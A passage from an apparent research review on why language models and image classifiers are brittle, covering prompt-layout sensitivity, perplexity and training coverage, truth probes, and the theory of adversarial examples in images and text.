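MMLU scores ranged from 13 to 86 percent, and most of the models lost similar amounts. On SQuAD, 20 of the 23 models scored between 91 and 97 by a measure that credits answers with a similar meaning, so a difference of a point or two could move a model several places in the ranking.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the prompt's layout. Sclar and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 70B. In 14 percent of the cases where one model led by at least 2 points with one layout, the other led by at least 2 points with a different layout. Both leads were statistically significant in about three quarters of these reversals. Significance tests account for the choice of questions but not the layout, so testing more questions in the same layout doesn't solve the problem. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting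 the range of scores across several layouts. They add that one layout can be enough for a developer who will always use it.

### Models from the second half of 2026

None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, on elementary tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. The test has 136 families of four questions. The questions in a family set the same kind of task but differ in names, clause order or picture details. The researchers ran every question six times to estimate how often a model would succeed on repeated attempts.

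| Success rate (percent) | One attempt | Four attempts at the same question | Four attempts at each question in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

The last column requires 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been independent across attempts, it would have met this requirement only 70 percent of the time. It did better because its failures were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model always failed and the rest from questions that it failed only on some runs, a difference that a single run of each question would not have shown.

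These models can still solve one question and fail a closely related one. This doesn't directly measure brittleness, because the correct answer may differ between questions in a family and the researchers chose questions that earlier models had failed. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question while mostly solving the other three, which suggests that question was harder. On families without pictures, the top nine models gave 16 correct answers in a row 83 to 97 percent of the time.

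Wording can also affect scores on tasks that have no correct answer. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's descriptions of alien creatures are, and it tests five rewordings of the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 with the original prompt and 6.57 with one that began "Picture an organism". It scored higher than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash with the original prompt, but lower than both when the prompt said that the creature had "evolved" on its planet. Each score is an average of only ten responses, and a writer might reasonably imagine a different creature after reading that it had evolved.

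## True and false statements in unfamiliar wording: a test of training coverage

If models fail on edited text because it is unlike their training data, they should make more errors as the text becomes less familiar. Researchers commonly measure familiarity by counting how often a text's words or phrases occur in the training data, or by using perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the text's words.

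### Common numbers and familiar prompts

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appear in the Pile, the corpus that the research group EleutherAI used to train the open model GPT-J. They then tested GPT-J on simple arithmetic. With two worked examples in the prompt, it solved 35.9 percent of the multiplication problems, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the rarest tenth. It solved 88.2 percent of the addition problems, with a gap of 16.8 points.

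Even the rare numbers in this test occurred millions of times in the corpus, so GPT-J had plenty of examples of each. Common numbers may also be easier to work with, since round numbers such as 10 and 20 appear often in text and are simple to multiply. Replacing one number with another changes the correct answer, so the experiment measures how well the training data cover a question's content, not its wording.

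Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, kept the task the same and varied the prompt. Meta's OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, sorted news articles by topic. It was right 40.9 percent of the time when the prompt asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2 percent of the time with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" The researchers first looked for their prompts in OPT's training data, but found only 9 of the 108 there word for word. They used perplexity instead, which for a text of N tokens is

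PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here P is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Suppose a typo lowers the probability of one token to 0.001. In a text of four tokens, the perplexity rises from 2 to 9.5, but in a text of 20 tokens it rises only to 2.7.

On the news task, accuracy was higher for prompts with lower perplexity (correlation −0.77). The correlation was −0.51 for sorting encyclopedia entries, but slightly positive for film reviews (0.14) and offensive tweets (0.18). The better news prompt also includes a request for a label, which makes it clearer as well as more familiar. Gonen and colleagues also used likelihood scoring, which Hua and colleagues later found can exaggerate differences between prompts.

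*Adam's Law* includes a better-controlled comparison. GPT-4o-mini rewrote school mathematics problems in more common and rarer words, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three annotators agreed that both versions meant the same as the original. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5 percent of the problems in common words and 63.6 percent in rare ones. Llama 3.3 70B solved 88.8 and 80.5 percent. On commonsense questions, the gap was only about 2 points. However, the common versions of the mathematics problems also had a reading level about two school grades lower, so a person might do better on them too.

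### Reading truth from inside a model

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tried to distinguish these causes by looking inside ten open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models are now old, but few later studies have looked at so many kinds of edit this way.

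When a model processes a statement, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers for every token. The researchers took the vector for the last token and trained two small classifiers, called probes, to decide from it whether the statement was true. One was a linear probe, which computed a weighted sum of the numbers, and the other was a small neural network. The third method was to ask the model whether the statement was correct and compare the probabilities of the two possible replies.

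They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The statements came from four datasets. The simplest, True-False, contains plain factual claims about subjects such as cities and animals. For MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, the researchers paired each question with one of its possible answers. They then edited the statements in several ways:

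- Typos changed one to five characters at random positions.
- Punctuation noise added a stray mark every 25 characters, or as often as every 5.
- "Yoda" word order moved parts of the sentence around, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Translation turned the statement into French or Spanish.
- Negation added a "not" or removed one.

The last of these edits does not preserve meaning. Negating a true statement makes it false, and vice versa, so Haller and colleagues reversed the truth value of each negated statement.

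### Why the researchers retrained the probes

A probe trained on ordinary statements may fail on edited ones because it learned the wrong pattern, even if the model's vectors still separate true from false. In an extreme case, *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a probe for honesty had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases.

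Haller and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new probe for every edited version of a dataset and testing it on other statements with the same edit. If the new probe also does badly, the information has become harder to find in the vectors.

The information may still be elsewhere in the network. The researchers chose the best layer using the unedited statements, kept it for the edited ones, and read only the last token. An edit could shift the information to a different layer or an earlier token, especially when it changes the word order. Some edits may also have removed the information. A random change to a name or date can make a true statement false, or leave a reader unsure what it says.

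### Separation falls as perplexity rises

On the unedited True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as the edits raised the statements' perplexity. It also fell on the other three datasets, where the neural probe's AUC started between 0.75 and 0.98.

To check whether perplexity reflects training coverage, the researchers used OLMo, whose training corpus is public. They counted how often each string of six tokens in a statement occurs in the corpus, averaged the counts and took the logarithm. Across 12 versions of the True-False dataset, this score correlated with perplexity at −0.69. The researchers call this correlation strong, but with only 12 versions its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. They repeated the main analysis with the counts in place of perplexity and again found that true and false statements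 were less well separated when the text was less familiar.

The count is also a rough measure, because one common phrase can make an otherwise new sentence look familiar. Suppose a statement contains five strings, four of which never occur in the corpus and one of which occurs 1,000 times. Its average count is 200, twice that of a statement whose five strings each occur 100 times.

The bigger problem is that typos and stray punctuation make text both less familiar and harder to read. The coverage explanation predicts a line that slopes down as noise increases, but the line would also slope down if the noise simply destroyed information.

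Translation helps to separate the two. It did not measurably raise perplexity, yet it lowered the AUC more than its perplexity would predict. The French sentences were ordinary French, so the model could predict their words well, but its training data may have contained those facts mostly in English. Errors by the translation program could also have contributed.

Negating the statements changed neither their perplexity nor the trained probes' AUC. The stable AUC does not establish robustness, because a retrained probe could succeed even if the model ignored the word "not". If the vector still encoded whether the original claim was true, the probe would only have to learn to reverse its answer. The third method, in which the model itself judges the statement, had no probe to learn this reversal, and its AUC fell noticeably.

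Word changes can also disturb information about grammar. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) used probes to recover a sentence's grammar from its vectors. The probes did worse when words were replaced with others of the same part of speech, and BERT was just as fragile as older embeddings that give a word the same vector in every sentence.

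### Correct answers and larger models

A model's knowledge might be more robust to rewording when the model can answer the question. Haller and colleagues tested this with the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly before editing. The AUC was higher for these questions than for the full set, but as the wording became less familiar, it fell at least as fast. For the neural probe, the slope was −0.67 for these questions and −0.53 for the full set.

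A model that answers the original question correctly may therefore still lose its internal separation of true and false when the wording is edited. The researchers did not check whether the model's answers became wrong where the AUC fell. They suggest that fragile knowledge is a key reason benchmark scores drop, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't measure how much of the drop it explains.

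The effect of model size depends on the method. The table gives the slope of AUC against perplexity, where a more negative slope means AUC falls faster as perplexity rises.

| Model | Neural probe, True-False | Neural probe, MMLU | Model's own judgement, True-False | Model's own judgement, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −1.30 | −0.71 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 | −1.95 |
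| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 | −0.92 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −1.66 | −0.70 | −1.46 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 | −0.70 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.04 |

The largest Llama model was by far the most fragile of the three when measured with the neural probe, but the most robust when measured by its own judgement of the statements.

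The slopes are hard to compare. Haller and colleagues describe them as standardised, but a line with a single predictor has a standardised slope between −1 and 1, and several of theirs lie far outside that range. If they are slopes per unit of perplexity, they make low-perplexity text look fragile. In a statement of 20 tokens, making one token 500 times less probable multiplies the perplexity by 1.36, whatever its starting value. A perplexity of 5 would rise to 6.8, and a perplexity of 20 would rise to 27. If the AUC falls by the same amount in both cases, the first slope is four times as steep. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, so this could explain some of the 70B model's poor result.

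The nearly flat lines for Gemma may not show robustness either. With the linear probe, Gemma 3 4B had a slope of 0.00 and a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets. Most likely, the probe could not separate true from false statements even before the edits, so its AUC started at about 0.5, which is chance level, and could not drop much further. The researchers left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, because its AUC started at only 0.59.

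### Familiar topics were not more robust

If training coverage protects a model against edits, its knowledge should be most robust on the topics its training data cover best. Haller and colleagues compared the 57 topics in MMLU and found no such pattern. Some of the most familiar topics declined fastest. The table shows seven of them, with results for Llama 3.1 8B and the neural probe.

| Topic | Perplexity | Average length | AUC before edits | Slope |
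|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 5.0 | 111 | 0.77 | −2.25 |
| High-school US history | 6.3 | 215 | 0.81 | −1.80 |
| High-school world history | 8.5 | 238 | 0.83 | −2.04 |
| Virology | 15.2 | 22 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Marketing | 15.4 | 27 | 0.91 | −0.79 |
| Sociology | 16.0 | 22 | 0.80 | −0.57 |
| Electrical engineering | 19.3 | 19 | 0.64 | −0.20 |

The training corpus counts don't predict the slopes any better. "Global facts" had the highest count and a fairly gentle slope of −0.51, while professional medicine had the third-highest count and the steepest slope.

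Text length accounts for the most extreme cases. Three history topics, professional law and professional medicine have much longer texts than the other topics, and they also have the steepest slopes. A probe that reads only the last token of a long passage may depend on a series of linked details, which noise can disrupt at many points.

The pattern is weaker without those five topics, but it remains. The ten remaining topics with the lowest perplexity have an average slope of −0.75, compared with −0.42 for the ten with the highest. The way the slope is calculated could produce a difference of this size, and topics such as virology had little separation to lose. So the results don't show that familiarity makes knowledge more fragile. But there is also no sign that familiarity helps, although a simple version of the coverage explanation predicts that it should.

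### Many texts on a topic, or many wordings of a fact

Haller and colleagues conclude that increasing the number and variety of a topic's appearances in the training data does little to improve robustness. Their measurements support only part of this, because low perplexity shows that a model can predict the wording of the original questions, but not how many different wordings of each fact it has seen. A model trained on thousands of medical texts that all state a fact in nearly the same words would predict that wording very well.

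Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, directly tested the effect of varied wording. They invented 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. They then trained the models further on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models learned to recite the texts but rarely answered questions about them correctly. A companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports an average accuracy of 9.7 percent. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences in random order, accuracy was 96.6 percent. Neither more training on the single version nor a larger model helped, so the gain came from the variety.

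Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. Models trained on varied biographies of each person stored the facts in the vectors for the person's name, so they could retrieve them when asked about that person. Models trained on a single biography per person tied the facts to the surrounding words instead.

The training data did not need every fact in every wording. Varying the biographies of only some people also made the models much better at answering questions about the others. Mixing questions into the first stage of training raised accuracy to 86.6 percent, even with only one biography per person.

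The experiment used artificial texts and small models, and turning a biography into an answer demands more of a model than handling a typo. But it changed how varied the wording was while keeping the facts the same, which a comparison of MMLU topics cannot do. Its result also fits the failure of Ribeiro and colleagues' visual model on "Which" questions, a wording missing from that model's training data.

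### How far an edit moves a model's internal state

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied how rewording affects a prompt as it passes through a model. They treated the network from a given layer onward as a function that takes the vector at that layer, called the hidden state, and returns the log probability of the correct answer.

Suppose two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states h₀ and h₁. If the two are close together, the change in log probability is approximately the gradient at h₀ multiplied by the difference h₁ − h₀. The gradient is a vector that shows how quickly the log probability changes in each direction. The product of two vectors can never exceed the product of their lengths, which gives

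|Δ log π(y)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where y is the correct answer and π its probability. If either factor on the right is close to zero, the two prompts must give almost the same result.

The researchers combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose. Typos usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by spacing and capitalisation errors, then paraphrases.

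A high bound allows a large change but doesn't show that one happens. If the gradient has a length of 0.1 and the distance is 70, the bound is 7, enough to make the answer about 1,100 times more or less probable. But the actual change also depends on the angle between the two vectors, and if they are at right angles, the change is zero. Two random directions in a space with 3,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, so the typical change would be about 0.13, which alters the probability by 14 percent.

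The formula also leaves out a remainder that is negligible only when the hidden states are close together. At a distance of 70, the remainder may not be negligible, so the "bound" could be too low. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation may introduce errors.

They contrast language models with an image classifier, in which the vectors for pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of the network. But they scaled the vectors to a length of 1 before measuring distances in the image classifier, and not in the language models. If two vectors both become 100 times longer without changing direction, the distance between them also becomes 100 times larger. Some of the growth in distance in the language models could therefore come from longer vectors, not from prompts moving apart in meaning.

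To test whether the distance matters, the researchers replaced the hidden state of one prompt with that of its rewording and let the model continue from there. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway through, and to 0.73 three quarters of the way through.

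Liu and Chu regard this as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity. The test shows that the difference between the prompts passes through the hidden state, but not that growing distances make some models more brittle than others. Copying one prompt's internal state into another should make their results more alike in any model, however robust, and the effect should be stronger when fewer layers remain after the copy.

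The bound tended to be higher for models whose answers varied more between templates, but only within each family, and each family had just two or three models. All 11 models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and several date from 2019. The researchers also found that the template usually affected the model's raw score for the correct option more than the question did, but a template that raises the scores of all the options equally doesn't change the answer.

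### Edits that a model easily learns to detect

Some edits do much more damage than others. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) found in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* that the most harmful edits tend to be those a model quickly learns to recognise.

They measured this by randomly labelling training texts 0 or 1, so the content revealed nothing about the label. They then edited a share of the texts labelled 1, which in effect made the edit a spurious token. If 10,000 texts were labelled 1 and the share was 1 percent, the model would have about 100 edited texts from which to learn that the edit means "1". An edit's learnability is the model's accuracy on edited test texts labelled 1, minus its accuracy on the same texts without the edit. If the model labels 90 percent of the edited texts correctly but only 40 percent of the unedited ones, the learnability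 is 0.5. The researchers repeated this with shares from 0.1 to 100 percent and combined the results into one score.

In a separate experiment, they trained models on ordinary text with the real labels and measured how much each edit changed their accuracy. They tested eight edits, including typos, shuffled words and digits in place of letters, on BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and TextRNN, an older type of network. Edits that models learned to detect more easily tended to reduce accuracy more. The correlation between learnability and robustness was −0.64 for IMDb reviews, −0.82 for Yelp reviews and −0.70 for pairs of questions from Quora.

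This is less obvious than it may seem, because the models in the second experiment had never seen the edits during training. An edit that greatly changes a text's internal representation would be easy to detect and likely to disturb the answer. That fits the coverage explanation, since unfamiliar tokens should stand out, but the severity of the edit could also explain it. Replacing letters with digits ("qui3t", "d3m3an0r") breaks up most of the tokens and slows down human readers too. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that learnability causes the loss of robustness.

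The easier an edit was to detect, the more it helped to add edited texts to the training data (correlations of 0.75 to 0.85). The researchers suggest training models to represent the original and edited versions similarly, which would make the edit harder to detect.

The results for doubled punctuation hint that earlier exposure matters. On the IMDb reviews, its learnability was 2.05 for TextRNN but 1.09 to 1.50 for the other three models, which had already been trained on large amounts of general text. Zhang and colleagues think similar punctuation may have appeared in these models' earlier training text, or that doubling it may change their tokens very little. They left this edit out of the Yelp results because customers had already written sentences like "The burgers are awesome!!"

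## Image classifiers at rising resolution

The two usual explanations for brittleness are poor training coverage and the very large number of dimensions in the input. Researchers developed the second mainly for images. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel it after pixel changes too small to see. Researchers find these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, by searching for changes that cause an error, and smaller changes are usually enough when the pictures are larger.

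### How tiny changes add up

The simplest image classifier multiplies each of the d numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A positive score might mean "cat" and a negative one "dog". Suppose each of the d weights is either 1/√d or −1/√d. Developers usually start training with weights of about this size because the typical size of the score then doesn't depend on the number of inputs. If the d inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the score is d × 1/d = 1.

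An attacker who may change each number by at most ε raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the others. Each change then moves the score by ε/√d in the same direction, and there are d of them:

d × ε/√d = ε√d

A black-and-white picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels on each side, has 784 inputs, so the attacker can shift the score by 28ε. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 inputs, which raises the shift to 388ε. If the directions of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the shift is ε for a picture of any size. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, random noise shifts both scores by about 0.01, while the attacker shifts the first by 0.28 and the second by 3.9.

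The result depends on the weights as well as on d. Suppose a picture is enlarged by replacing each pixel with four copies. If the classifier gives each copy a quarter of the old weight, every picture keeps its old score, and changing all four copies by ε has the same effect as changing the original pixel by ε. With random starting weights, each copy instead gets half the old weight, with a random sign, so the four weights partly cancel when the four pixels are equal. An attacker can change the four pixels in different directions so that nothing cancels, which has twice the effect of changing the original pixel.

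Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, extended the calculation to networks with many layers. For a small ε, an attack raises the network's loss L by approximately

ΔL ≈ ε Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

They proved that before training, when the weights are still random, each derivative is of the order of 1/√d, so the sum grows in proportion to √d. The proof covers almost any arrangement of ordinary layers, but not the now-common networks with shortcuts past some of their layers.

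Training changes the weights, so the researchers tested whether the growth persisted after training. They enlarged the 32 × 32 pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten kinds of object, to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. They trained separate networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters. Accuracy on unedited pictures was the same at every size, but the sum of the derivatives still grew with √d, and the larger pictures were easier to attack. The attacks changed each value by at most 0.08 percent of its range, about a fifth of one step in an ordinary picture with 256 brightness levels.

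The researchers also trained networks on attacked pictures, a standard defence. As this training got stronger, vulnerability grew less with picture size, and eventually it did not grow at all. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Defended networks with the same accuracy were equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as if they had learned to treat the copies of a pixel as a single pixel.

Copied pixels add no information, so the researchers repeated the test with real photographs of 256 × 256 pixels and smaller versions of them. Ordinary networks were again more vulnerable at larger sizes. But the defended networks, whose training had discouraged the weights that attackers exploit, achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones.

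The derivatives were also much larger on test pictures than on training pictures, and this gap grew with √d. The researchers suggest that away from the training pictures, networks may return to roughly the sensitivity they had before training. If so, the two usual explanations are connected, because high dimension does the most harm where the training data has poor coverage.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized pictures from three collections and found that under most attacks, robustness first rose with picture size and then fell. They suspect that networks trained on very small pictures overfit, since those networks were also less accurate on unedited pictures. When they added training pictures, robustness declined at first, then improved once there were very many, including artificial ones. By that stage the networks' derivatives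 had shrunk to almost nothing, which can make attacks that rely on derivatives fail even if damaging edits still exist.

### When almost every picture is near a boundary

Another argument depends on the geometry of the input space and applies to any classifier. For example, a classifier might call a picture "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. If each picture consists of 150,528 values chosen at random between 0 and 1, there are so many values that the average is within 0.0015 of 0.5 in 95 percent of pictures. In those pictures, raising or lowering every value by 0.0015, less than half a brightness level, is enough to reverse the label.

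Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that fills at least half of the space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied it to the space of all possible pictures. Take a class of pictures whose label covers no more than half of that space. A random picture from the class is either already misclassified or within a distance ε of a picture with a different label, with a probability of at least

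1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects the exponent, and this version includes that correction. U measures how tightly the class is packed, and is 1 if the pictures are spread evenly over the whole space and larger if they are crowded into part of it. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3 percent. In a picture with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 means changing each value by about 0.0026, or two thirds of a brightness level.

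Real photographs are spread unevenly. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and average brightness varies from night scenes to snowfields, so most photographs are far from the boundary between "bright" and "dark". If a class fills only a share v of the space, U is at least 1/v, which can be too large for the formula to give any guarantee.

Shafahi and colleagues recognised this problem and tested the role of dimension by enlarging pictures of handwritten digits. They proved that doubling the width and height by copying pixels doubles the distance at which an attack becomes unavoidable. The distance between any two pictures also doubles, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack in principle. Ordinary networks still became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. Networks trained on attacked pictures behaved as the theorem predicted.

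Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with the object pictures in CIFAR-10. Both tasks have ten classes and almost the same number of input values per picture (3,136 and 3,072), but the object pictures were far easier to attack. They conclude that the variety of the pictures matters more than the number of dimensions. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, likewise considered it unclear whether the theory applied to real pictures, and developed a method for estimating concentration from a dataset.

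### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. This avoided enlarging pictures by copying pixels, which is artificial, and comparing digits with photographs, which changes the task. The three tasks were to identify 15 kinds of vegetable seed, to identify 30 kinds of food, and to tell which of ten image generators had made a picture. For each task and resolution, they trained four types of model, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, making 192 models in total.

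For the most robust model at each resolution, the table gives the smallest distortion that fooled it on 90 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly. The distortions are converted to the typical change in a pixel's value, in brightness levels out of 256.

| Pixels per side | Seeds | Food | Image generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
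| 400 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

A picture of 400 × 400 pixels has 39 times as many values as one of 64 × 64, so the √d rule predicts that the change needed to fool a classifier will be about six times smaller. For these models it was 2.4 to 4.8 times smaller. For some undefended models it shrank much more. On the image generators, the change needed to fool a ResNet-50, a widely used type of network, fell from 0.67 to 0.06 levels, a factor of more than 11.

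The number of inputs to the network can't be the whole explanation. One of the four model types used CLIP, a network that accepts only pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, so the researchers resized every picture to fit, and the number of inputs was the same at all four resolutions. Yet the change needed to fool the undefended version on food pictures was 2.6 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64. Sharper pictures also contain fine detail that blurred ones lack. If a model relies on that detail, an attacker can disrupt the detail with faint changes. Fine detail is probably most useful for telling image generators apart.

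The researchers then checked whether the pictures met the assumption behind the concentration argument. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box that held all its pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures varied most. The space of all possible pictures has sides of length 1. For an average class of seeds, the typical side of the box was 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 × 96. With 27,648 sides of length 0.05, the box fills almost none of the space. U is then so large that the lower bound on the probability of a successful attack falls below zero.

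Some of this shrinkage probably comes from the method. The calculation needs more pictures than dimensions, but there were only 300 photographs of each kind of seed, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each photograph by flipping, rotating and filtering it. At 96 × 96 pixels, they had to estimate the spread in 27,648 directions from roughly 30,000 related pictures. Those pictures would show almost no spread in many directions even if the true class were wider. But the box was already too small at 32 × 32 pixels for the guarantee to be useful.

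The models became easier to fool as resolution rose, although the best-known theorem predicting this does not apply to them. A robust classifier could in principle separate classes that occupy small regions, provided those regions are far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the weakness comes from the shape of the data or the design of the networks.

### What a word swap can do

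A 20-word text written as one-hot vectors over a 50,000-word vocabulary has a million coordinates, and replacing one word changes two of them. The calculation for images relied on small changes to every coordinate, which aren't possible in text.

In the linear case, vocabulary size also doesn't affect how far swapping a word can move the score. Only 20 of the million inputs are non-zero, so weights of about 1/√20 are enough to keep the score at its usual size. A swap removes one weight and adds another, which moves the score by at most 2/√20, or about 0.45, whether the vocabulary has 5,000 words or 500,000.

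Text is more comparable to an image when its words are represented as embeddings. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked image classifiers by changing only a randomly chosen share of each picture's values. When they limited how much each value could change, success depended on that limit multiplied by the share of values they could change. An attacker with access to a twentieth of the values therefore needs changes 20 times as large as one with access to all of them. Swapping one word in a 20-word text also affects a twentieth of the embedding coordinates, and the changes can be large because the swap replaces a whole row of the embedding table. But the attacker has to use the row of an existing word and can't choose the new numbers freely.

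A large vocabulary can still help an attacker by offering more swaps to choose from. As an illustration, suppose each possible swap shifts the score by a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of N such shifts grows roughly as

√(2 ln N)

The table compares this with the linear image classifier. Both columns show how many times larger the effect found by search is than a typical random one.

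| d or N | All d pixels changed together (√d) | Best of N single swaps (√(2 ln N)) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.3 |

With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-word text has about a million one-word variants. Doubling the vocabulary raises the best swap's effect by about 2 percent, while doubling the number of pixels raises the attacker's effect by 41 percent. Real swaps are not independent, since synonyms tend to have similar effects, so the best swap's effect probably grows even more slowly. Chance correlations between rare words and labels can make some swaps more damaging, but these correlations depend on the training data as well as vocabulary size.

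Changes do add up when an attacker can replace many words, as in the earlier example of a review with ten chosen synonyms. If each word has five synonyms and the effects are random as before, the best synonym shifts the score by 1.16 on average, and 20 chosen swaps have about five times the typical effect of 20 random ones. With 200 swaps, the ratio is about 16, because it grows with the square root of the number of words replaced, as the effect on an image grows with the square root of the number of pixels. This helps explain why searches such as TextFooler succeed, but not why doubling a question mark has an effect, since that is a single change.

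The concentration argument is also weaker for short texts. Shafahi and colleagues have a second formula for an attacker who may change only k of a picture's n values, but by any amount. The probability of success is at least

1 − 2U · e^(−k²/n)

With U = 1 and n = 150,528, changing 1,000 values, less than 1 percent of them, is enough to reach 99.7 percent. The same kind of inequality holds for strings of independently chosen words. For 20 words, it gives no guarantee if the attacker replaces three or fewer, and reaches about 99 percent only when the attacker replaces ten. Few sentences would keep their meaning after ten replacements, and the words in real sentences are not independent.

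### Text classifiers with larger embeddings

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, tested the effect of dimension directly by varying embedding length. They trained ten LSTM classifiers on IMDb film reviews and ten on tweets, with embeddings of 100 to 1,100 numbers per word. They attacked each classifier with synonym swaps, using a method based on TextFooler, then gave the edited texts to the other nine trained on the same dataset.

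| Accuracy (percent) | IMDb reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited texts | 91–95 | 79–82 |
| Texts edited to fool the same model | 22–33 | 56–67 |
| Texts edited to fool a model with another embedding length | 68–86 | 65–75 |

The researchers conclude that attacks are sensitive to dimension, because the edited texts did much less damage to models with embeddings of a different length. But they trained only one model for each length, and two models with equally long embeddings and different random starting weights might have shown the same gap. The search also stopped as soon as the label changed, so many of the edited texts may have been only just enough to change the original model's label.

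The results suggest that the difference in the length of the models' word vectors mattered little. On reviews edited to fool the model with 1,000 numbers per word, the model with 1,050 was 75 percent accurate and the model with 100 was 78 percent accurate. If length were the cause, the model with 1,050 should have been much less accurate than the model with 100.

Poor transfer between models is a different matter from brittleness. If more dimensions made text models more brittle, attacks should have done more damage to the models with longer embeddings. On the reviews, accuracy after an attack averaged 29 percent for the five shortest embeddings and 25 percent for the five longest, a small difference that could be due to chance. On the tweets, it averaged 60 percent for the shortest and 65 percent for the longest, so the models with longer embeddings were more robust. This fits the calculation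 for word swaps, because longer embeddings do not give an attacker more words to choose from.

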